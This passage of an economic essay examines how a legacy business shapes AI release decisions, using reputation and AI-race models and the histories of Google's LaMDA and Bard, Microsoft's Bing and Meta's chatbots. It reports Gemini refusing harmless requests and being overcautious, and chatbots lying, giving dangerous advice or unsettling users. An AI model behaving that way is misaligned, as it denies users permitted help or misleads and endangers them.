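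Shavell's judgment-proof problem has the opposite effect, because a lab can ignore damage beyond what it can pay. Together, the two arguments suggest that a legacy business makes a firm bolder about losses that would cripple a lab without exceeding the lab's assets, and more careful about much larger ones. The cushion also depends on the loss staying at $5 billion, and by the hostage argument the loss could spread to the firm's older products.

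### One careless product among many

A firm might expect a good search engine and a good email service to make up for a carelessly made chatbot. Cai and Obara (2009), in *Firm reputation and horizontal integration*, modelled a similar temptation for a firm that sells in several separate markets. Customers have only imperfect evidence of the firm's quality, such as ratings, and judge it by the average across all its markets. If that average drops below a cut-off, customers in every market leave or stay only at a heavy discount.

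In this model, merging several firms into one helps in two ways. A lapse in one market puts the income from all of them at risk, and the firm's average rating across markets depends less on luck than a single rating does. But the merged firm can neglect one market while looking after the others, and its average rating will barely change.

The temptation to be careless can outweigh the larger punishment, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose careless work lowers a product's rating by 10 points, and luck makes a one-product firm's rating vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Customers set a cut-off rating that a careful one-product firm falls below in 5% of years. A careless one falls below it in 64% of years.

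Now suppose a firm has ten such products. Averaging luck across them reduces the standard deviation to 3.3 points. If customers again set the cut-off at the 5% level, they will catch a firm that neglects all ten products in 92% of years. A firm that neglects only one lowers its average by a single point, which raises its chance of punishment from 5% to 9%. Neglect therefore adds 4 percentage points to its risk, compared with 59 for the one-product firm. Although the ten-product firm has ten times as much to lose, its expected loss from neglecting one product is about 30% smaller.

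Cai and Obara prove that, under fairly mild conditions, neglect in a single market is the hardest kind to deter. Customers can still deter it by setting a stricter cut-off, but they will then punish careful firms for bad luck more often. The model therefore predicts that a merged firm will sometimes find it harder to keep customers' trust than separate firms would, not that large firms cheat.

Size is most likely to add little to a firm's reputation when customers buy often and information spreads quickly, because small firms can then maintain a good reputation on their own. Cai and Obara think chains may be common among hotels and car-rental companies because customers seldom return to the same place. Many people use search engines and chatbots every day, so these products are a poor example of the benefits of size.

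It is less clear how well the argument applies to AI. Cai and Obara's model concerns similar products, and they warn that it doesn't directly apply to product lines of obviously different quality. Customers may not average a chatbot's dangerous advice with the accuracy of a maps service, especially if the advice is in the news. A firm that builds one AI model into search, email and office software also can't neglect that model in only one market. Dilution is therefore a more plausible worry for a separate chatbot app than for AI built into everything a firm sells.

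### When the division gains and the company pays

Cai and Obara treat the firm as one decision-maker, but the people who most want to release an AI product often run only the AI division. Nocke and Strausz (2022), in *Collective Brand Reputation*, studied companies in which each product is good only if both headquarters and the product's local manager make an effort. Customers judge the shared name by the combined results.

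A shared name makes it easier to hold headquarters to account, because customers see more evidence of its work. It has the opposite effect on local managers, who keep the benefit of cutting corners while everyone who uses the name shares the damage. Nocke and Strausz mention a 2014 report on poor hygiene at Burger King restaurants in Cologne. The company tried to blame the individual restaurants, but German customers blamed the whole chain.

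A legacy business restrains a company only if someone responsible for the whole company decides whether to release early. In the earlier example of an early release worth $1 billion, the integrated firm waited because its expected loss was $1.75 billion, most of it in the legacy business. If the head of the AI division is responsible only for AI results, she counts only $0.25 billion of that loss and wants to release, as the specialised lab did.

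A chief executive can reduce the problem by requiring approval for every release. Giving staff shares in the whole company also helps, because they then lose a little when any part of it suffers. Nocke and Strausz find that local managers should receive a larger share of revenue than they bear of costs, which gives them more to lose if customers desert the brand. They also find that a company should sometimes split its products between brands. A company with four products, for example, may do best with two brands of two products each. Even the best arrangement leaves some of the problem, and it leaves more when local managers do more of the work. If that holds for AI, the problem is worse at a firm that leaves most safety testing to its AI division than at one whose headquarters does much of it.

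A specialised lab may have less to lose than an integrated firm, but it largely avoids this conflict because most of what it could lose belongs to the people who decide on the release.

### What money changes in a race

Whether cheaper funding makes a race more dangerous depends on who gets the money, as a standard model of such races helps to show. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s finishes first, so a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

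A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. That gives the runner-up a payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it accepts defeat, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, and its payoff would be no better than the 0.2 it gets from losing, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake,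 where Δ is the leader's lead.

The model doesn't include money, but money can affect a team's capability, and a legacy business can affect how much its owner minds losing the race.

| Change | Lead (Δ) | Runner-up's dislike of losing (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| All teams become equally more capable | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
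| Funding helps the leader pull ahead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Funding helps the runner-up catch up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The runner-up fears defeat more | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

If every company gets the same amount of cheap money, AI arrives sooner but safety levels don't change, whereas if the leader gets it, the race becomes safer. The argument that diversified revenue speeds up racing is strongest when a rich company is behind and can pay to catch up, or when a rival's victory would threaten its older business, as Google feared would happen to search.

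Cheap internal funding can also bring in more competitors. In a model of the race where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ is the range of possible capabilities, and e is how strongly teams dislike losing to a rival. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, going from three teams to five reduces safety from 0.67 to 0.4. A company that used advertising revenue to enter late would lower safety in this way.

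The model can't settle the dispute with the restraint view, because it leaves out the hostage argument. It assigns every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster, whatever else the team owns. It also assumes that a team can become safer only by slowing down, whereas a rich company could hire more testers and lose less time. The model is better suited to the largest catastrophes than to a chatbot's embarrassing answers.

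### The labs have money too

Specialised labs have raised enormous sums without a legacy business to fund them, which suggests that such funding does not give integrated firms a decisive advantage. OpenAI announced rounds of $40 billion in March 2025 and $110 billion in February 2026. Anthropic raised $16.5 billion in two rounds in 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. These amounts total almost $200 billion, excluding anything the labs raised later, such as the proceeds of Anthropic's listing.

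The four integrated firms spent more than that on capital projects in one quarter of 2026. This comparison makes the labs look poorer than they are, because they rent much of their computing power and the owners of the data centres carry much of the building cost. The labs also get some of their capital from integrated firms. Amazon promised $50 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion, and Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic. Profits from integrated firms' older products therefore help to pay for racing by labs that have no such products to protect. This supports the claim that diversified revenue speeds up the race, but weakens the claim that it makes integrated firms race faster than labs.

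Money may not be the main limit on speed at the moment either. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned between July and September because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, according to 王. Jassy said customers were taking up Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. When chips and buildings are in short supply, an extra billion dollars speeds up development less.

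Outside investors can still set conditions. The Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut OpenAI's 2025 round to $20 billion if the company hadn't restructured by the end of the year, and $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment also depended on conditions. In principle, investors could demand more safety testing in the same way, and a firm that pays for its own AI would avoid that pressure. But SoftBank's condition was about corporate structure. Unless investors start asking for caution, a firm that doesn't need their money avoids very little pressure to be safer.

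Internal funding probably matters more when investors lose confidence. A lab that depended on investors would have to cut back quickly, although Anthropic's fast-growing revenue has made it less dependent on them. Even without outside funding, Alphabet would have had $42.3 billion of operating cash flow in the quarter that alarmed its shareholders.

Diversified revenue also matters for a company that has fallen behind. Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, in October 2026, after roughly doubling its capital spending in a year. Investors have backed newcomers too, but on a much smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion in July 2025, about ten days of Meta's capital spending that year.

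## Google's caution over chatbots, and what ended it

Between 2020 and early 2023, Google first kept its chatbots from the public and then released one in a hurry, though it had the same search business to protect throughout. The delay is the best-known evidence that a legacy business restrains its owner, while the hurried release is some of the best evidence that this restraint fails once a rival gets ahead.

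### Three years of refusals

In 2018, after staff protested its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published AI principles that included a promise to build and test its systems for safety. Around that time Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. He and his colleagues named it Meena.

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced Meena to the public. (Adiwardana is De Freitas's other surname.) Adiwardana and Luong had paid people to judge whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for human speakers and 56% for a prize-winning older chatbot. Judges had to mark a reply as not making sense if it seemed factually wrong, but they didn't rate whether it was harmful. Google offered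 no public demonstration, and Adiwardana and Luong gave safety and bias as the reasons.

The main account of events inside Google is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation of March 2023. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the Meena chatbot until 2020, said the team had asked for a limited release, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had blocked wider releases for various reasons. Some employees were also thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had gone badly wrong in 2016.

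Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and made it more than fifty times larger. Pichai presented it at Google's annual conference in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. He told the audience that it was early research and "doesn't get everything right", according to SiliconANGLE (2021). In Google's announcement that day, *LaMDA*, two vice-presidents called minimising risks such as bias and misinformation the company's "highest priority".

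De Freitas and Shazeer had meanwhile been trying to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice helper on phones and home speakers, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives stopped short of a public demonstration, according to unnamed sources cited by Fox Business. Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay at Google but wouldn't promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI.

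Blake Lemoine, another Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. By his account, it dropped the plan when his belief that LaMDA was sentient began to cause controversy among staff. Lemoine is a weak witness on this point because Google had fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, and his story gives him a large part in the decision. He also gave a different date in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, where he said Google had planned a full release for the end of 2022. Google may have postponed the release, but nobody else has confirmed either plan.

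Google withheld an open-ended chatbot but gave the public limited access to LaMDA. At the May 2022 conference, it announced a second version and an app for trying it out (*Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen*, 2022). In August, it began admitting small groups of Android users in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. They could use only guided demonstrations, including one about dogs.

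OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At the staff meeting in December, an employee asked Dean and Pichai whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for some time. People usually quote only Dean's warning about reputational risk, but Entrepreneur reports that he also told staff Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". According to 9to5Google (2022), he accepted that chatbots met a need people seemed to have.

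### Why Google waited

The participants, and people watching from outside, have offered at least six explanations. They differ a good deal in who stands behind them.

| Explanation | People running Google, on the record | Departed staff, unnamed staff and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for reputation | Dean and Pichai, 2022; Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin, 2025 | Unnamed current and former staff |
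| Poor accuracy | Pichai, 2021 and 2025; LaMDA's researchers, 2022 | Users of tools built on LaMDA |
| Fear for search advertising | None | Unnamed staff |
| Cost of serving answers | None as a reason for the delay | Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst |
| Internal disputes over AI ethics | None | Unnamed staff; Lemoine |
| Incumbents' slowness with new technology | Brin, 2025, in part | Unnamed and former staff |

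Fear for its reputation is the explanation for Google's caution with the best first-hand support. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Pichai says that in 2022 the chatbot hadn't reached a level at which people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He meant Google in particular. Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, told Stanford students that the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

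All these statements date from after ChatGPT's success, when caution was a more flattering explanation for Google's delay than a lack of foresight. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, gave four weeks before ChatGPT came out, when he had no delay to excuse. He said it wouldn't be responsible for Google to let people produce text and images in bulk without controls, and that the company had "an important stake" in the quality of information. He spoke of responsibility rather than reputation, but the two are hard to separate for a company whose business is answering questions.

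The evidence that LaMDA was inaccurate is also strong. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's research paper on the model, measured *groundedness*, the share of the model's factual claims that authoritative sources supported. Making the model larger improved its conversation but did less for groundedness or safety. Training it on people's judgements and letting it look things up improved both, though it still fell short of human performance. Google called its attempt to measure safety "very early work" in the paper. Later tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

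But ChatGPT had the same fault, and OpenAI released it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the technology behind it wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. According to Smith (2026), in *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, Fox, a senior Google search executive, was surprised that ChatGPT was so slow and inaccurate and that people took to it anyway. Poor accuracy made an embarrassing failure likely at either company, so it doesn't explain why only Google was deterred.

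Fear of losing search advertising might explain Google's caution. A search page that gives one direct answer has less room for adverts than a page of links, and employees told the Washington Post that this was one reason for not hurrying to change search. They also mentioned legal liability if Google's own answer turned out to be harmful or copied. No serving executive has given advertising as a reason, though executives would have had little wish to do so. Advertising could explain caution about a chatbot inside search, but it doesn't explain Google's other decisions well. A small demonstration of Meena in 2020 would have displaced no adverts, and LaMDA would have displaced few in Assistant, which people mostly used to check the weather or make appointments. Google held LaMDA back from Assistant too, although 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020*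 argued that Assistant suited LaMDA better than search did, because people expect less accuracy from it.

The cost of serving answers has a similar weakness as an explanation for Google's caution. Thillien told O'Brien in February 2023 that ChatGPT's answers were too expensive and too inaccurate to threaten Google's search business. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that month that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. That is a good reason not to answer billions of searches with a chatbot, but it is not a reason to refuse access to a few thousand researchers.

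The disputes over ethics began too late to have caused Google's caution. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, which Google denies. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, followed two months later. By then Google had already refused to release Meena. The disputes may well have prolonged the caution, since current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that years of controversy had made executives wary. Gebru told the Washington Post, "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," which suggests that the ethics staff had little power to hold a product back.

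### Disruption as a rival explanation

The most serious alternative to reputation as an explanation for Google's caution is that large companies are usually slow to adopt technology that could replace what they sell. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business scholar, made this idea famous in the 1990s as the innovator's dilemma. An established firm listens to its customers, who want better versions of what they already buy. A disruptive product starts out worse by those customers' standards and earns less, so the firm neglects it until a newcomer has improved it. Xerox invented the technology in plain-paper copiers, but when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable machines in the 1970s, it took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market.

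Economists can explain this caution without assuming that the firm is short-sighted. In a hypothetical example, a firm earns $100 million a year from search, and a chatbot would earn $120 million but make search worthless. A newcomer that built the chatbot would gain $120 million, while the search firm would gain only $20 million because it would lose its search income. The search firm therefore has much less reason to build the chatbot, as long as it believes that nobody else will. Once a rival is clearly going to build one, the search firm will lose its old income either way, so it has as much to gain from building a chatbot as the newcomer does.

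Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Brin said Google underinvested after publishing the transformer paper in 2017 and didn't take the technology as seriously as it should have. Nick Frosst, who left Google to co-found the AI start-up Cohere, told the Washington Post that large companies concentrated on using AI to improve their existing businesses. Google was already using BERT, an earlier language model, in search. A former employee told Bloomberg that Google engineers had such trouble getting access to the company's best models that they tried out ideas on other companies' models first.

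But Google had invested in chatbots, whereas Xerox neglected small copiers. Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 of its own specialised chips for nearly 58 days, tested it in a product with half a billion users and showed it on stage. Disruption theory explains why a firm doesn't invest in a technology better than it explains why a firm won't let outsiders try one that already works.

Gebru's explanation combines the two. She thought Google was slow because, in the Washington Post's paraphrase, it "lacked a strong enough business incentive" to risk its reputation. In the earlier inequality, poor accuracy raised p, the chance of a failure, and concern for the brand raised s, the share of the legacy business that a failure would destroy. Lost adverts and expensive answers reduced G, the gain from releasing early. This is probably the best reading of the record, but it means the case shows only that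 concern for reputation can outweigh a small expected profit.

Companies without a legacy business to protect can be cautious too. OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, saying that people could use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a huge scale. Staff can also push a company to take more risk. Besides De Freitas and Shazeer, researchers left Google to start Cohere, Adept and Inworld AI, and the Washington Post described Google's top AI talent as restless. Under the theory of reputation, staff are among those who leave when a firm is careless, but some of Google's most valuable staff left because of its caution.

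### Code red

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Pichai declared a "code red". Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin For AI* (2023) quotes a January 2023 New York Times report that the two founders, who had largely stayed away since 2019, came back for several meetings and approved plans to put more chatbot features into search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products that year. The New York Times described ChatGPT as possibly the first notable threat in decades to a search business worth $149 billion a year. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak also feared that language models would take market share from Google and disrupt its place as people's way into the internet, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*.

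The New York Times also reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. According to the employees, senior leaders changed the company's appetite for risk in December and decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

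That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, met the group responsible for upholding the AI principles. Google scored products on several measures before release. Gennai told the group that child safety would still need 100%, but that fairness might not have to reach 99%. A score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

Google then asked employees to try its new chatbot, Bard, which used LaMDA's technology. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

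The accounts of the final decision agree on the main facts but not on who was responsible. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which her reviewers had found that Bard wasn't ready. The New York Times, in an article Picciano excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, separately reported that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Gennai said on the record that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders. The group chose a "limited experimental launch" with more safeguards and disclaimers. If she is right, the decision was more the leadership's than one manager's, which makes it better evidence of how the firm weighs risk.

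Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed". Lawyers sometimes reviewed a new feature within a day, and the team prepared in a week what might once have taken a quarter.

Google still wanted to protect the search brand, but rather than holding the chatbot back, it gave it a different name and told people not to confuse the two. At a staff meeting described by Fortune (2023), Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said, "Bard is not search." He admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it that way. In Cabral's model, some sellers do better with separate names, and a firm that uses them has less reason to be careful. Bard was widely known to be Google's, so the separation was incomplete. A mistake in Bard's first advertisement hurt Alphabet's share price in February, but Google still launched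 the chatbot the next month.

The sequence is also evidence about whether principle had been holding Google back. Bard wasn't safe by the reviewers' standards in March 2023, so a rule against releasing unsafe chatbots would still have applied. A defender could reply that ChatGPT had also changed the moral position, because people who couldn't use Google's chatbot would now use OpenAI's, so withholding Bard protected fewer of them. Some Google employees did believe that Bard was safer than its competitors. But the employees who spoke to Bloomberg and the New York Times described a race, and none of them made that argument.

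### Adding the cost of waiting

The earlier example had an integrated firm that would gain $1 billion by releasing a model early, at a 5% risk of a $35 billion loss. Its expected loss was $1.75 billion, so it waited. ChatGPT added a cost of waiting. If w is the share of the legacy business that the firm loses to rivals by holding its product back, it now waits only if

p × (D + sL) > G + wL

If delay costs 0.5% of the $1,500 billion business, or $7.5 billion, the right side rises from $1 billion to $8.5 billion. That is far above $1.75 billion, so the firm releases. It would release even if delay cost just over 0.05% of the business.

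The integrated firm can become willing to take more risk than the specialised lab. With $8.5 billion to gain and $35 billion to lose, it accepts a risk of failure of up to 24%, compared with 2.9% before ChatGPT. The limit for the lab, which has no older business to defend, remains 20%.

A larger legacy business wouldn't make the firm wait here, because L is on both sides of the inequality. When L is very large, the other terms hardly matter and the firm waits only if p × s is greater than w. In the example, p × s is 0.1% whether the business is worth $1,500 billion or $15,000 billion. To make the firm wait despite a 0.5% cost of delay, a failure would have to destroy at least 11% of the legacy business instead of 2%. The hostage argument therefore depends on a condition that the theory of shared names leaves out. The AI product must be able to damage the old business by failing, but a rival's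 product must not be able to take much of that business while the firm waits. This is especially unlikely to hold for a company that sells adverts beside answers, because a rival's chatbot can answer the same questions.

ChatGPT probably lowered s as well. Pichai said he was excited when it came out because he "knew the window had shifted", meaning that people had shown they would accept a flawed chatbot. Fox told Smith that rushing out a product earlier would have been wrong for Google, and Smith took him to mean that the company's brand required a competitor to go first. If customers punish a chatbot's mistakes less once they are used to them, the second company to release has less to fear than the first. This kind of restraint delays a risky product until a company with less to lose has made it normal. In the example, halving s would be enough to remove the firm's reason to wait, even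 with no threat to search.

The threat to search may have been smaller than Google feared. By May 2026 its chatbot, now called Gemini, had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Alphabet's first-quarter revenue that year was about $110 billion, and Smith called the earlier talk of an innovator's dilemma premature. Being late in 2022 didn't ruin the company, but that doesn't show Google could safely have waited longer, since it recovered only after three years of racing. Managers also have to act on the losses they expect, and in December 2022 Google's leaders had good reason to fear a large one, though they couldn't know how large.

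### Microsoft and Meta

Google was one of three integrated firms with chatbots ready at about this time, and the other two were less patient.

| Product | Company and release | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft, March 2016 | Users got it to praise Hitler and call for a race war | Withdrawn in under a day |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta, August 2022 | Racist comments | Defended and left online |
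| Galactica | Meta, November 2022 | False and biased summaries of research | Withdrawn after three days |
| Bing chatbot | Microsoft, February 2023 | Factual errors and disturbing conversations | Kept online with shorter chats |
| Bard | Google, March 2023 | Factual errors, and dangerous advice in staff tests | Released as an "experiment" |

Meta released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, without pressure from a rival. This counts against a simple version of the restraint view, in which any firm with a large legacy business holds back. Meta instead applied its caution to the chatbot's design. BlenderBot changed the subject if a user asked about religion, for example. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023. Before launching a product, Meta employees also had to answer questions about how the public might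 misinterpret it, and public relations staff reviewed some projects.

Galactica, a model for summarising scientific work, fits the restraint view better. Meta withdrew it within three days because of criticism, whereas OpenAI would probably have kept it online. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later with many of the same faults and stayed online. By January, Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster. There were two quick withdrawals before ChatGPT and none after it. That is too little evidence to prove anything, especially since BlenderBot stayed online despite its own scandal, but it matches the change at Google.

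Microsoft's behavior is harder to reconcile with the restraint view. It had a legacy business about as large as Google's and had already suffered the kind of embarrassment that Google's staff feared. It still went ahead with a planned chatbot after its ethicists and other employees warned, in documents written about ten months before Bard's launch, that the underlying technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

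The Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, soon behaved strangely. A two-hour conversation with it left Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023). Critics told NPR that Microsoft might not have studied the chatbot's behavior in long conversations, and that more laboratory testing might have caught the problem (GBH, 2023). Microsoft called the product a work in progress and limited the length of chats. In March, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues by email that stopping to worry about problems they could fix afterwards would be an "absolutely fatal error". He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term simply because it started first.

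Microsoft's small share of search is the obvious explanation for this boldness. Bing handled about 3% of the world's searches in early 2023, and Google more than 90%. Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue, so it could gain a great deal while putting few searches at risk. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, seemed to enjoy the imbalance. At the launch he taunted Google about having to "dance". Pastis (2023) quoted Pichai's reply that Nadella had said it so that journalists would ask about it. Microsoft also makes most of its money from selling software, and it can charge for a chatbot that drafts documents. O'Brien pointed out that the benefit was less clear for Google, which depended on adverts beside search results.

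Microsoft's small share of search explains only part of its behaviour. It gave Microsoft more to gain from moving first and limited the damage to its search business if the chatbot failed. But it also meant that no rival's chatbot could take much search income from Microsoft, which should have made the company more patient. Office, Windows and cloud computing were still at risk if customers judged them by Bing, so the explanation works only if Microsoft expected that they wouldn't. It may have learned that from Tay, whose failure embarrassed the company but did no obvious harm to its sales of office software.

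Microsoft released AI more slowly in Office than in Bing, though the two products used much the same technology. It began admitting the public to the Bing chatbot through a waiting list in February 2023 and dropped the list in May. It announced an AI assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs in March, but offered it first to about 20 business customers, then to several hundred, and put it on general sale only in November, to large companies. The comparison is a rough test, because connecting a chatbot safely to companies' private files takes time, so caution isn't the only possible reason for the difference. But the pattern is what one would expect if a legacy business restrains its owner mainly in the products that earn the money and leaves it free to take risks with the rest.

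## What AI failures have cost integrated firms

The integrated firm in the earlier example held its model back because a failure would have destroyed 2% of its legacy business. No company publishes the real percentage. The closest available measure is the change in a company's share price after its AI goes wrong, because the price reflects what investors expect the company to earn from all its products for years ahead. Most of the cases involve Alphabet, which lost roughly $100 billion of market value within days of a chatbot's mistake in February 2023 and again in February 2024. It is much less clear how much of those losses came from lost trust.

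### Reading a fall in the share price

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any one company, so analysts first subtract the market's movement. The *market-adjusted return* is the percentage change in a company's share price minus the percentage change in a broad index, such as the S&P 500, over the same days. If a share falls 5% while the index falls 2%, its market-adjusted return is −3%.

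Some shares usually swing more than the market. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes how expert witnesses allow for this in an event study. They use past prices to estimate how strongly the share follows the market and its industry, then predict its return on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return. If the share in the example normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the index, its predicted return is −2.4% and its abnormal return is −2.6%.

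The next step is to explain the remaining loss in value. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, did this for all 585 firms that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. Part of that loss was a correction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. Karpoff and his colleagues estimated the correction, then the fines and legal settlements that investors expected, and attributed the rest to lost reputation.

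| Part of the loss | Share of the loss | For a firm worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the false accounts | 24.5% | $9.3 million |
| Fines and settlements | 8.8% | $3.3 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $25.3 million |

Lost reputation cost these firms more than 7.5 times as much as legal penalties did. The loss was larger at firms that relied heavily on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. This is some of the best evidence that losing its reputation can severely harm a company.

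The effect may be much weaker for AI. These firms had misled their own investors, whereas most AI failures are accidents. The firms were also small by today's standards. Even the largest tenth had an average market value of $16.3 billion, less than 1% of Alphabet's in early 2024.

A more basic problem is that Karpoff and his colleagues find the reputational loss by subtraction, so it includes anything they failed to subtract. After a chatbot makes a mistake in public, customers may trust the company less, which is a reputational loss. But investors may also decide that the company's models are worse than a rival's and expect it to lose business however careful it becomes. Subtracting legal costs doesn't separate these two effects, so for an AI failure the remainder is probably closer to an upper limit on the reputational loss than to an estimate of it.

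### The Gemini images

In early February 2024, Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini and let it make pictures of people. Users soon found that it drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) describes a black George Washington and racially diverse soldiers in Hitler's army, and says Gemini refused equivalent requests for pictures of white people.

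Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, said Google took bias seriously and designed its image tools to "reflect our global user base" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). He said this worked for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical subjects needed more care. Two days later, Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice-president in charge of search, explained more fully that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

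Earlier AI systems had often produced racist and sexist results, and Google was trying to avoid repeating this. On this account, its fear of that embarrassment helped cause the opposite one. Reputational exposure can make a company think hard about the criticism it expects but not test more widely for unexpected problems.

The complaints spread on Wednesday 21 February, and the next day Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people but kept the rest of the chatbot online. The following Tuesday, Pichai wrote to staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and that people trusted Google's products because the company had always tried to give them accurate and unbiased information. He also promised changes to how the company tested and launched products.

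Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said on the Monday that the feature should return within a couple of weeks. Google restored it in late August, six months after the pause, and at first only for paying customers. So Google withdrew a faulty feature within about a day and held it back while rivals offered something similar, as the restraint view predicts. Google gave up fairly little, though, since few people would have chosen a chatbot mainly for its pictures of people.

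### What the images cost Alphabet

Reports of Alphabet's loss in market value ranged from $70 billion to $96.9 billion, mostly because they covered different periods. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* appeared during trading on Monday 26 February, when the shares were down as much as 4.4% and the company had lost more than $70 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* measured the loss from the pause until the middle of the next week. Over that period, the shares fell 5.4% and Alphabet's value dropped from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, a loss of $96.9 billion before rounding.

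Many outlets reported a loss of $90 billion for the Monday alone, but that figure is hard to reproduce and is probably just imprecise. A 4.4% fall from $1.798 trillion is about $79 billion, and a $90 billion loss would have required a 5% fall.

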